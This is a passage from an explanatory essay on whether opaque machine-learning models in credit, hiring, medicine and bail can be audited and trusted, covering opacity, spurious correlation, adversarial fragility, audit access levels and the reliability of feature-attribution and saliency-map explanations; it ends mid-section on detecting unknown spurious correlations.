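# Opacity, spurious correlation and adversarial fragility: whether machine-learning decisions can be audited and trusted

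## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A programmer who wants to tell fraudulent card payments from honest ones gathers past payments that the bank already knows to be one or the other, then runs a procedure that fits a mathematical function to them. The fitted function is a model. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies now use models in decisions about people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines disclosure rules for the makers of such models in consumer credit, job applicant screening, banks' capital requirements, and bail and sentencing.

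Critics of machine-learning decisions say that nobody can follow how a model reaches its answer (opacity), that the model may depend on patterns in its training examples that have nothing to do with the matter being decided (spurious correlation), and that a person can reverse its output by making a small, deliberate change to the input (adversarial fragility). They infer that nobody can properly audit such systems, or that nobody should trust them. Whether the inference holds depends partly on what "audit" and "trust" mean, and partly on a premise that the critics tend to leave unstated.

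### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, write a model as a function y = f_θ(x) and give fraud detection as an example. Here x is a list of numbers, called features, that describe a payment. They might include the amount, the hour and the distance from the last purchase. The output y is the label, fraud or benign. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine how the model combines the features. The number of parameters ranges from perhaps a dozen in a simple scoring formula to billions in a large neural network.

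Training sets the parameters. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs the labelled payments through the function and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the true labels. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss does not depend on why a payment is fraudulent, the function can come to rely on any feature that helps to lower the loss, including one that is only spuriously correlated with fraud.

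A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a model will do well on new cases. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey written for philosophers, that a deep neural network can fit pure noise and then fail on new data. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on that part. If these held-out cases are a random sample of the population the model will meet, their success rate is an unbiased estimate of its future accuracy, and standard statistical methods can bound the likely error. With 10,000 held-out cases, the chance that the estimate is off by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand. This holds even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

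The guarantee has conditions. If a developer adjusts the model after seeing the test result and tests it again on the same data, the model begins to fit the test, and later estimates will overstate its performance. The guarantee also covers only the training distribution, the population of cases from which the examples came. When a model trained in one hospital is used in another, or when customers change their habits, there is a distribution shift, and Grote and colleagues say plainly that the theory then offers no guarantee.

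### From a prediction to a decision

A classifier typically produces a score, such as a probability of 0.07 that a payment is fraudulent. The score affects the customer only once somebody sets a threshold and decides what happens when a score crosses it. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs a bank 10 euros in phone calls and lost goodwill, and that letting a fraud through costs 190. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, blocking costs less on average whenever the score exceeds 10/(10 + 190), or 5 per cent, so the bank blocks this payment. A second bank that uses the same model and gets the same score, but has costs of 50 and 150 euros, sets its threshold at 25 per cent and lets the payment through.

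The consequences of a model's output differ a lot between fields. A lender refuses a loan applicant who scores below the cut-off, and the applicant bears much of the harm if the refusal was a mistake. A diagnostic score often goes to a clinician who has other evidence and can overrule it. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the clinician makes better decisions with the score, and Grote and colleagues would ideally test this with randomised trials.

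A long record supports statistical prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), which takes up the psychologist Paul Meehl's case for statistical over clinical judgment, calls such prediction "never worse and often better". It also warns that populations change faster than anyone can update the rules, and that the rules suit interventions with simple outcomes. Some complaints about automated decisions concern the threshold or the penalty, and a better model would not resolve them.

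### Audit, access and trust

An audit is a check of a system against a stated criterion by someone other than its maker. The criterion might be an error rate, equal treatment of two groups, or a legal requirement. How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the maker gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the parameters and the model's internal activity, and the paper's definition also includes permission to train the model further. Training data, source code, documentation and the maker's own test results are separate from the model, and an auditor may have these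 without having the model's parameters, or the reverse.

In most of the settings that *Adversarial Multiplicity* covers, regulators or courts may ask for black-box testing, and most also allow requests or orders for training data or source code. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an open dispute in which auditors press for deeper access and companies resist, citing trade secrecy and privacy. Their experiments suggest that the access auditors need depends on what they are testing. More queries and computing power mattered most for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, while access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another.

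Audits need to distinguish three questions in particular. Suppose a bank's model has just refused a loan. An auditor may want to know how often the model errs, which black-box access and a good sample of cases with known outcomes are enough to establish. The auditor may instead want to know why the model refused this applicant. Outputs alone are poor evidence of that, since the reason lies in the computation. According to *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's grounds for wanting such reasons include catching errors, adding facts that the data lacked and letting the affected person contest the result. Or the auditor may want to know what the model will do with untested cases, such as next year's applicants. The auditor can only infer this because, as Casper and colleagues note, there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

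Trust here means reliance on a system's outputs that is backed by good reasons. Many philosophers require more. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the literature, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", often goodwill, commitment or responsibility. For example, a patient may rightly feel betrayed by a doctor, but not by a light bulb. Koskinen, writing about science, argues that AI applications cannot take responsibility, so people can only rely on them, and that opacity makes this reliance blind. The definition used here leaves out responsibility but keeps the question of whether the reliance has to be blind, which evidence could settle.

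### The argument in premises

With these terms fixed, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Trusting a system with decisions about people requires good evidence that its outputs will be right in the cases it will meet.
2. Opacity removes the evidence that comes from inspecting reasons. A loan officer's colleague can ask for the grounds of a refusal and judge whether they bear on repayment; nobody can do this with an opaque model.
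3. Spurious correlation weakens the evidence that comes from test accuracy. If a feature predicts the label only in the population that supplied the examples, the held-out cases share the quirk and the test does not expose it.
4. Adversarial fragility weakens the inference from tested inputs to nearby untested ones. A correct answer on one image says less about a near-identical image if a small alteration can flip the output.
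5. No other evidence can fill the gap.
6. Therefore nobody has good enough evidence to trust the system, and an audit cannot supply it.

Marcus (2018) makes all three complaints in *Deep Learning*, which lists ten limits of neural networks. Marcus argues that the networks are not transparent enough, do not inherently separate causation from correlation, and are easily fooled. Researchers had got them to mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs and 3D-printed turtles for rifles. Marcus concludes that the networks' answers "often cannot be fully trusted", which is milder than the conclusion above. Marcus also writes that the long-run importance of opacity "remains unclear", since it might not matter if systems were robust enough, and accepts that deep learning excels at classification with fixed categories, given plenty of data and a test set that closely resembles the training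 set.

In *Machine learning* (2018), a popular article drawn from a public lecture, the mathematician Chris Budd argues that using machine learning to vet job applications cannot be justified. He cites black boxes, false correlations and the example of a defaced stop sign. He also argues that using a machine to make decisions is unethical when people do not trust it to decide well. He does not consider whether years of checked results in a particular use might earn that trust.

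*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) gives a more careful version of the argument. Its central example is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the empty space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if such a model were accurate, a correct diagnosis from it would be like reading the right time off a stopped clock. Trust requires that users be in a position to know the output is correct, and knowledge requires what philosophers call safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Let d(w, w′) measure how different situations w and w′ are. A verdict in w is safe if it is also true in every w′ close to w where the model gives the same verdict. The distance d cannot simply be the distance between images, because moving the patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation.

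The safety condition supports the worry about spurious correlation, except where a model uses an irrelevant feature and still always answers correctly. Vandenburgh constructs a toy model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 when z exceeds 0.5. The irrelevant quantity y (also 0 or 1) enters the calculation, yet the answer is always right. Finding an irrelevant feature inside a model is therefore a warning, and further tests are needed to show whether it does harm. What counts as irrelevant also varies. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, find that researchers variously ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, generalises to new data, matches what a human would use, or causes social harm.

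Vandenburgh disagrees with the sceptics about adversarial fragility. People are easy to fool too, for instance with a mule painted as a zebra, but they can still know a zebra when they see one at the zoo. The important question is whether attacks are likely where the system operates, and a hospital can sometimes address that risk by controlling who can access its image files. The fourth premise therefore counts against a filter that spammers probe every day, but much less against a model whose inputs no adversary can reach.

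### The missing premise

If premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true of a system, one source of evidence is gone and two more are weaker than they look. The remaining evidence could still be enough, so the argument also needs premise 5.

People often accept substitutes for inspection. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, observe that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround aviation. Philosophers called computational reliabilists make a similar case for opaque software. As Grote and colleagues describe this position, a user may be justified in relying on a model because of formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgment of relevant experts. They add that a history of success and expert judgment both presuppose a field with settled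 standards, which the arrival of machine learning tends to unsettle. Institutional evidence can fail in older fields too. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years with no medical qualification.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, rejects the sceptical conclusion so far as it rests on opacity. Baron argues that although some kinds of trust may well require explanations, the kinds that are appropriate towards AI do not. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends this view against Ning Fan, who holds that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. As Robertson puts Baron's claim, people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system given "a sound inductive basis". Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to Koskinen that scientists who classify things by eye cannot guarantee that they used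 only the relevant features either, yet trusting them can still be rational.

These replies mainly challenge the premise about opacity. An inductive basis is a record of past successes together with a reason to expect more of them, and spurious correlation and adversarial fragility are reasons to doubt that expectation. So even if Baron is right that explanations are unnecessary, the sceptic could still be right if nobody can establish that the record will carry over to new cases. The dispute then depends on how good the inductive evidence can be made, which is largely an empirical matter and varies from system to system.

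### Different systems, different verdicts

The systems in use in 2026 range from credit scorers with a handful of inputs to multimodal models that take in text, images and sometimes sound and perform thousands of tasks. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) distinguishes glass-box systems, which an expert can inspect, black-box systems trained for one job, and general-purpose models, which developers train broadly and then adapt. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) accepts that many narrow applications are only slightly opaque, but treats large language models as opaque both in practice and in principle.

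For a small credit scorer, the premise about opacity may be false. An auditor with white-box access can read the weight on every input and notice if an input is a bad stand-in for ability to repay. Readable models can't always replace complicated ones, because simple models are hard to build for text and images, as Savulescu, Babic and Cohen note. A hospital's image classifier is therefore likely to be opaque, and shifts between sites are a serious concern. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts that by 2030 regulators will withdraw or restrict several black-box clinical tools they have already cleared, or require human safeguards for them, because performance drops from one site to the next.

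General-purpose models make it harder to say what counts as a held-out test. Grote and colleagues ask whether a model trained on most of the internet can still be tested on unseen data, and whether it means anything to call a case outside the training distribution. Members of the public can also type whatever they like into such a model, so hostile inputs are a normal part of its use. But some of its work can be checked directly, unlike a credit score. For example, a programmer can run the code it has written and see whether it works.

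## Kinds of opacity and what each one prevents

A bank's loan model may be opaque to a refused applicant because the bank won't show it to anyone, because the applicant can't read what the bank shows, or because nobody, including the bank's own engineers, can say what rule the model follows. The premise about opacity treats these as a single condition, but they call for different remedies and make different audit questions hard to answer: how often the model errs, why it gave one particular output, and what it will do with untested cases.

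### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Jenna Burrell drew this distinction in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about classifiers with social consequences, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, and disclosure removes it. How much secrecy limits an audit depends on what is kept secret. Outsiders who cannot submit cases or see any results cannot answer any of the auditor's questions. If they can submit cases whose correct answers they already know and see the results, they can measure the error rate while the model itself stays hidden. Disclosure informs only the people who receive it, so if a bank cites trade secrets and shows its model only to a regulator, in confidence, the applicant learns nothing more.

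Burrell's next form is technical illiteracy. A judge who receives a model's source code and weights may be unable to use them. Training the judge or hiring an expert would fix this. This form of opacity hardly hinders a competent auditor, but the people who have to act on the audit must take the auditor's word for why the model refused someone.

The remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it is useful. In a passage that Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meaning. Training a model adjusts thousands or billions of numbers at once, whereas a person deciding on a loan thinks about a few named things, such as income and arrears. This mismatch has no obvious remedy, because an expert with full access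 to the numbers and the technical training to read them may still not know why the model refused an applicant. Not knowing the model's rule also makes it harder to predict where it will go wrong on untested cases, though it does not affect the error rate.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* separates opacity in practice, where a model is understandable but too big for anyone to work through, from opacity in principle, where no human can understand it at all. It also points out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

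### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

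The weaker definition covers every case in Burrell's list, and most household machines as well. Of Burrell's forms, only the mismatch of scale might meet the stronger definition, since secrecy and ignorance are not part of anyone's nature. What counts as opaque also depends on the meaning of "relevant". Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count, and that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know how it turns its input into a reading. If a nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works, an auditor who only wants an error rate may not need to know a model's inner steps either.

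Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each of which can be present without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

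Creel's examples show that programs can be opaque for reasons other than learning from data. Climate modellers patch their programs with fixes that have no theoretical motivation, until nobody can state the algorithm that the whole program follows. Cosmologists knew which function they wanted two standard software packages to compute, but found coding errors only when they ran both and compared the results. When cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, the fault does not appear in the algorithm or the code.

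### A network with every parameter published

Suppose a bank publishes every parameter of a neural network that scores loan applications. The network takes 30 features, passes them through two layers of 200 units each and produces one score. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The network has 46,601 parameters, which is very few by the standards of 2026.

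Anyone can now check a refusal by hand. It takes 46,200 multiplications, and a clerk who does one every ten seconds will finish in about sixteen working days. The clerk will have followed every step from the application to the score, so the network is structurally transparent in Creel's sense.

The clerk ends up with a score and 400 intermediate numbers. Suppose unit 117 of the second layer came out at 2.3. This is a weighted sum of 200 other numbers, each computed from 30 features, and nobody designed it to stand for anything. The clerk knows how the training procedure works and every value it produced, but still can't state the rule the network uses to separate good applicants from bad ones. So the learned algorithm is opaque even though the code is not. Tracing the next applicant's score takes another sixteen days and may involve different units. Creel makes a similar point against definitions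 under which a model is transparent if a person can step through one prediction in reasonable time. A program might have one path that is easy to follow, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, and be incomprehensible everywhere else.

An auditor can still learn a good deal from a published model. The auditor can rerun an application with 1,000 euros more income and see exactly how the score changes. This shows whether the extra income would have changed the decision for that applicant, but it doesn't give a rule for other applicants.

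The parameters also don't record what data the bank fed into the network. If a clerical error put monthly income in a field meant for annual income and caused the refusal, an auditor could not find the error by reading the parameters. Creel's example is a risk score that uses prior arrests to predict reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same conduct, the score reflects that bias. An auditor needs to know how the data were collected to see this, and reading the algorithm or the code does not help.

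### What makes a network opaque

Different writers have attributed the opacity of deep networks to their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity, the lack of any defined meaning in their internal units, and the way they are trained. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tests each explanation separately against two definitions of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data.

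To test whether a property causes opacity, add it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and see whether the model becomes opaque. Søgaard starts with small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine one simple probability per feature.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
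| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can grasp a million nested if-then rules, but each single value in a big tree or Naive Bayes model is easy to compute from the data |
| Continuous values | No | No | Small Naive Bayes models reason with probabilities and are easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and so are simple tax systems |
| Internal quantities without a set meaning | No | No | Physicists lump variables together all the time, as when mass stands in for volume times density |
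| Training in small batches whose order affects the result | No | Yes | Even a network with two parameters depends on an order of examples that nobody stored |

Søgaard also proposes, as an empirical hypothesis without a proof, that no small model is inference-opaque. If this is right, some popular remedies don't solve the problem. Developers can often prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million still has 50,000. A summary short enough to understand has to omit details, and the more it omits, the less faithful it is to the original model.

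A developer could remove training-opacity by recording everything that happens during training, but the record would itself be opaque because of its size. Søgaard estimates that a full account for n parameters and m batches would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions, which comes to about 22 trillion for the bank's small network and 10,000 batches. An auditor who wants to know which past customers made the network less likely to approve a certain kind of applicant will probably not get a complete answer.

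There is a strong case that size makes models opaque, but the test may too easily rule out missing meanings as another cause. Nobody can hold a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters in mind, so it counts as inference-opaque. But an auditor who suspects that it penalises a particular postcode can look up the probabilities for that postcode. In a deep network, the same influence may be spread over thousands of unlabelled units, and finding it is a research project. Søgaard would answer that this is still a matter of size, since a unit that combined only two or three inputs would be easy to interpret. That may be so, but a large model with labelled parts is still much easier to audit than one without them.

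Søgaard also holds that the inner workings of a network are never hidden, only too complex to take in, whereas *Practical Judgment* considers systems based on neural networks opaque in principle as well. If Søgaard is right, better tools for summarising networks would help a great deal. *Practical Judgment* also describes a system that may rewrite its own program during operation, so that afterwards nobody can be sure what code was running. This case is harder to dismiss as mere complexity. The missing knowledge is about what happened during the run, so a thorough log would be a better remedy than a smaller model.

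### Understanding a system by its purpose and behaviour

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that the attention to mechanism is misplaced. Somebody built the system for a purpose, somebody decided that it was good enough to use, and others can demand to see their reasons. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives those people rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Kroll calls the answers an intensional understanding of the system and pairs it with an extensional one, which comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. On this view, opacity mostly reflects the power that those who run a system have over those who are subject to it. Kroll considers it malpractice for a company to deploy a system it has no good grounds to rely on, and thinks that calling the system inscrutable makes excuses for the company.

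Measurement can explain a surprising amount. Kroll cites COMPAS, a tool that scores arrestees in the United States to support decisions such as bail. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. This disparity turned out to result from the difference in arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everybody.

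In a hypothetical example, police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of those who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 500 who were not rearrested. In group B it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10 per cent of the 800 who were not rearrested. This calculation doesn't require looking inside the tool, and it explains the disparity better than a list of weights would.

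Kroll's approach works well for finding out how often a system errs and on whom. It also examines whether the people in charge set sensible goals, which inspecting the model would not reveal. It does much less for a defendant who wants to know why his own score was high. Kroll concedes that it can be hard to tell why a certain advertisement reached a certain person, but regards this as a design choice, since the advertising company could have built the system otherwise. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it doesn't explain the defendant's score.

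Untested cases are a more serious difficulty. Kroll says that a credit model that relies on how well borrowers dress should fail its review, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. If clothing is a named input, a reviewer will spot it. But the developers of the Covid-19 detector in Vandenburgh's example could describe its purpose and design honestly without mentioning the empty space above the shoulders, because they did not know the model was using it. Design documents record the developers' intentions, which can differ from what training produces. Testing might expose the problem if somebody thinks of the right test, but Kroll accepts that audits are not guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

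Outsiders also have to rely on whoever reads the documents and runs the tests. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, uses Humphreys's notion of opacity to describe an old pattern in governments. A ruler who cannot monitor a whole population sets up a bureaucracy but cannot monitor that either, and the inspectors appointed to watch it add another opaque layer. An audit regime for public-sector models would probably have the same problem. Schliesser treats opacity largely as a drawback to be weighed against the benefit of the output. On that view, another layer of inspection is worth having only if the problems it catches outweigh the opacity it adds.

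### Are people any more transparent?

The sceptic compares the model unfavourably with a loan officer, whom a colleague can question. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this comparison overrates the loan officer. Hunches and first impressions drive many such decisions, and a smartly dressed applicant may do better than an unshaven one. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards without noticing. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to demanding that machines reveal their internal workings when judges and officials need only justify their decisions in terms of ordinary beliefs and aims. Young (2022) reports a psychological explanation of this double standard from Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained algorithms because they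 wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Søgaard goes further, arguing that doctors are more opaque than networks. Mary, a doctor, happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and sleeps badly, gets the diagnosis and suspects that his eyebrows were the reason. If he complains, a medical board would have trouble finding out, because Mary may not know herself and nobody has a record of the patients who shaped her judgment. With a network, the board could print out every step. It could also alter the eyebrows in Eric's photograph and rerun the case as often as it liked, which it can't do with Mary.

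This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that human decisions are transparent, but it may not show that people should stop asking for more transparency from machines. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* states the argument as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second, arguing that AI can pose more risk than human decision-makers even when it is equally opaque. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, because they evolved slowly and in similar environments, and long experience has taught people what to expect from them. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change fast. A model may therefore discriminate in ways that are less familiar than a prejudiced official's, and the discrimination may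 be hidden in new ways too.

Hill offers no measurements of how predictable humans or AI are. He also allows that the difference might disappear if people had observed AI over a long time and found it as predictable as humans. This concession is significant because it means that a long enough record of behaviour could serve the same purpose as the transparency Hill wants.

Another reply, which Zerilli and colleagues quote from Mittelstadt and colleagues, is that human decision-makers can in principle state their rationale when asked. A stated reason is useful even if it was invented or misdescribes how the official decided, because a reviewer can check whether it is lawful, whether the file supports it and whether the official applied it to the next applicant. A reviewer cannot make these checks on a bare score. A language model can supply fluent reasons, but Hill warns that plausible reasons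 may disguise the process that produced the decision.

Human mistakes may also be spread across more applicants than the mistakes of a shared model. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of good applicants. If their loan officers err independently, a good applicant who tries both has a one in 400 chance of being refused by both. If both lenders run the same model on the same data, the chance is one in twenty. Real loan officers share prejudices, so the true gap is smaller. Hill's claim that human opacity is uniform can still hold, since people can go wrong in similar and familiar ways without all misjudging the same applicant. The gap is more a reason to seek second opinions, or for lenders to use different models, than to look inside any one model.

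A person often reviews a model's output before acting on it, and how much the model's opacity matters then depends on what other evidence that person has. *Practical Judgment* describes a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. The guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and lets him go, without ever learning why the system was wrong. If the same software controlled a weapon that fires by itself, nobody would be there to catch the error. Its users also could not confine it to safe situations beforehand, since they may not know what mistakes it is liable to make. Like the guard, a radiologist can check a model's output against the image, but a benefits officer who receives only a risk score has little to check it against.

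The patient or claimant can question only the human. The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes that AI will give doctors more time for their patients and restore the trust between them. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) argues instead that machine learning is likely to damage trust, understanding and communication between clinicians and patients. Opacity is one reason to take this argument seriously. If a doctor follows a recommendation she cannot explain, her patient can still ask for her reasons, but the honest answer is that the system recommended it and has usually been right.

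## Explanations computed after the decision, and models simple enough to read

A doctor who can't explain a model's recommendation could run a second program to find out what it was based on. Such a program produces a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the decision and separately from the model. Most popular methods are feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the credit for one output. If an attribution is faithful, meaning it describes what the model actually computed, an auditor could use it to learn why a model rejected a particular loan applicant, and might notice that the reason has nothing to do with repayment.

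### How the main methods assign credit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only black-box access to a model. To explain one case, such as a refused loan application, it generates random copies of the application with every feature slightly changed and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a straight-line formula to the resulting scores, with one coefficient per feature and a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 random copies per case. If the coefficient on income is 0.03 per thousand euros, then among very similar applications, another 1,000 euros goes with a score about 0.03 higher. The formula may not hold for an increase of 10,000 euros.

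Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payout among players. Here the features are the players. Let g(T) be the model's average output when only the features in the set T are known, minus its average output when none are. With n features, the credit of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_T [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|))

where the sum runs over every set T of the other features, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size as T. This is the average amount by which the output moves when somebody reveals feature i, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, works through a model that predicts loan defaults. For one borrower the model's output was 1.00 and the average output was 0.53, so the credits had to share out 0.47.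 The current unpaid balance received 0.36 of this. The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30, so software such as the SHAP package estimates the sum.

A saliency map is an attribution for images. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how fast the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and computing it exactly requires white-box access. Each pixel's value is displayed as a brighter or darker spot. Among the many variants, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that the pixels' attributions sum to the difference in score between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and GradCAM takes the gradient at a late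 layer, which highlights coarse regions instead of individual pixels.

### One model, two attributions

Shapley values have a mathematical justification that LIME lacks. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes that they are the only attribution method that satisfies four axioms, including that the credits account for the whole output and that a feature disconnected from the output gets no credit. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that many versions are in use, because the axioms don't determine how to apply the formula to a model and its data. In particular, someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown.

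Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the example of a model that has two inputs and outputs the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 half the time. For a case where both are 1, one variant calculates the average output with only x2 known by drawing x1 from its overall distribution, which breaks the correlation between the inputs. The other variant preserves the correlation by drawing x1 from cases where x2 is 1.

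| Features known | Average output, correlation broken | Average output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation is broken, revealing x1 raises the average by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and revealing x2 never changes it, so x1 gets a credit of 0.5 and x2 gets 0. When the correlation is respected, whichever feature comes first raises the average by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. The two calculations therefore give an auditor different answers about whether the model uses x2.

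Janzing and colleagues argue for breaking the correlation, because the question is what the inputs do to the output inside the program, and changing x2 there does nothing. This is hard to dispute if the auditor is asking about the mechanism. But suppose x1 is a postcode and x2 is membership of an ethnic group that lives there. The credit of 0.25 for x2 is then false as a description of the code, but still a useful warning that the score tracks ethnicity. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accordingly treats neither choice as right in general.

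*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also describes a practical drawback of each variant. Respecting the correlations means modelling how all the features depend on one another, which is hard. Breaking them means running the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. A second model that outputs x1 times x2 agrees with the first on every case in the data, and the variant that respects the correlation gives both models the same credits, 0.25 each. The other variant gives the first model 0.5 and 0 and the second 0.25 and 0.25, but only because the models behave differently on inputs that nobody will ever submit.

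### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map's convincing appearance is weak evidence that it is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In another check, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

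Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, producing nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative credits disappeared almost at once. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed the difference. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

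*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, when a picture contained several objects and the label depended on only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map clearly differed from that of an untrained network. The 2018 failures may therefore have occurred partly because the pictures had only one thing to highlight. Passing the checks also proves little, since a map can change with the parameters and still misrepresent what they do.

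Explanations are hard to check because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest looking for agreement between different methods, but add that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each must first give consistent results across related cases. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tries to supply a reference answer instead. Its test set starts from X-rays on which experts have boxed a finding, and keeps only those where editing the boxed region shows that the region drives the model's answer. This approach needs both expert boxes and suitable editing software, and chest X-rays are so far the only kind of medical image for which both are publicly available.

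Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network uses, not how it uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the map of the evidence that it is a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it is a flute.

### Finding a fault nobody has named

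Auditors hope above all that explanations will expose spurious features they had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by building faulty models. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if the rate was below 10 per cent for every mark.

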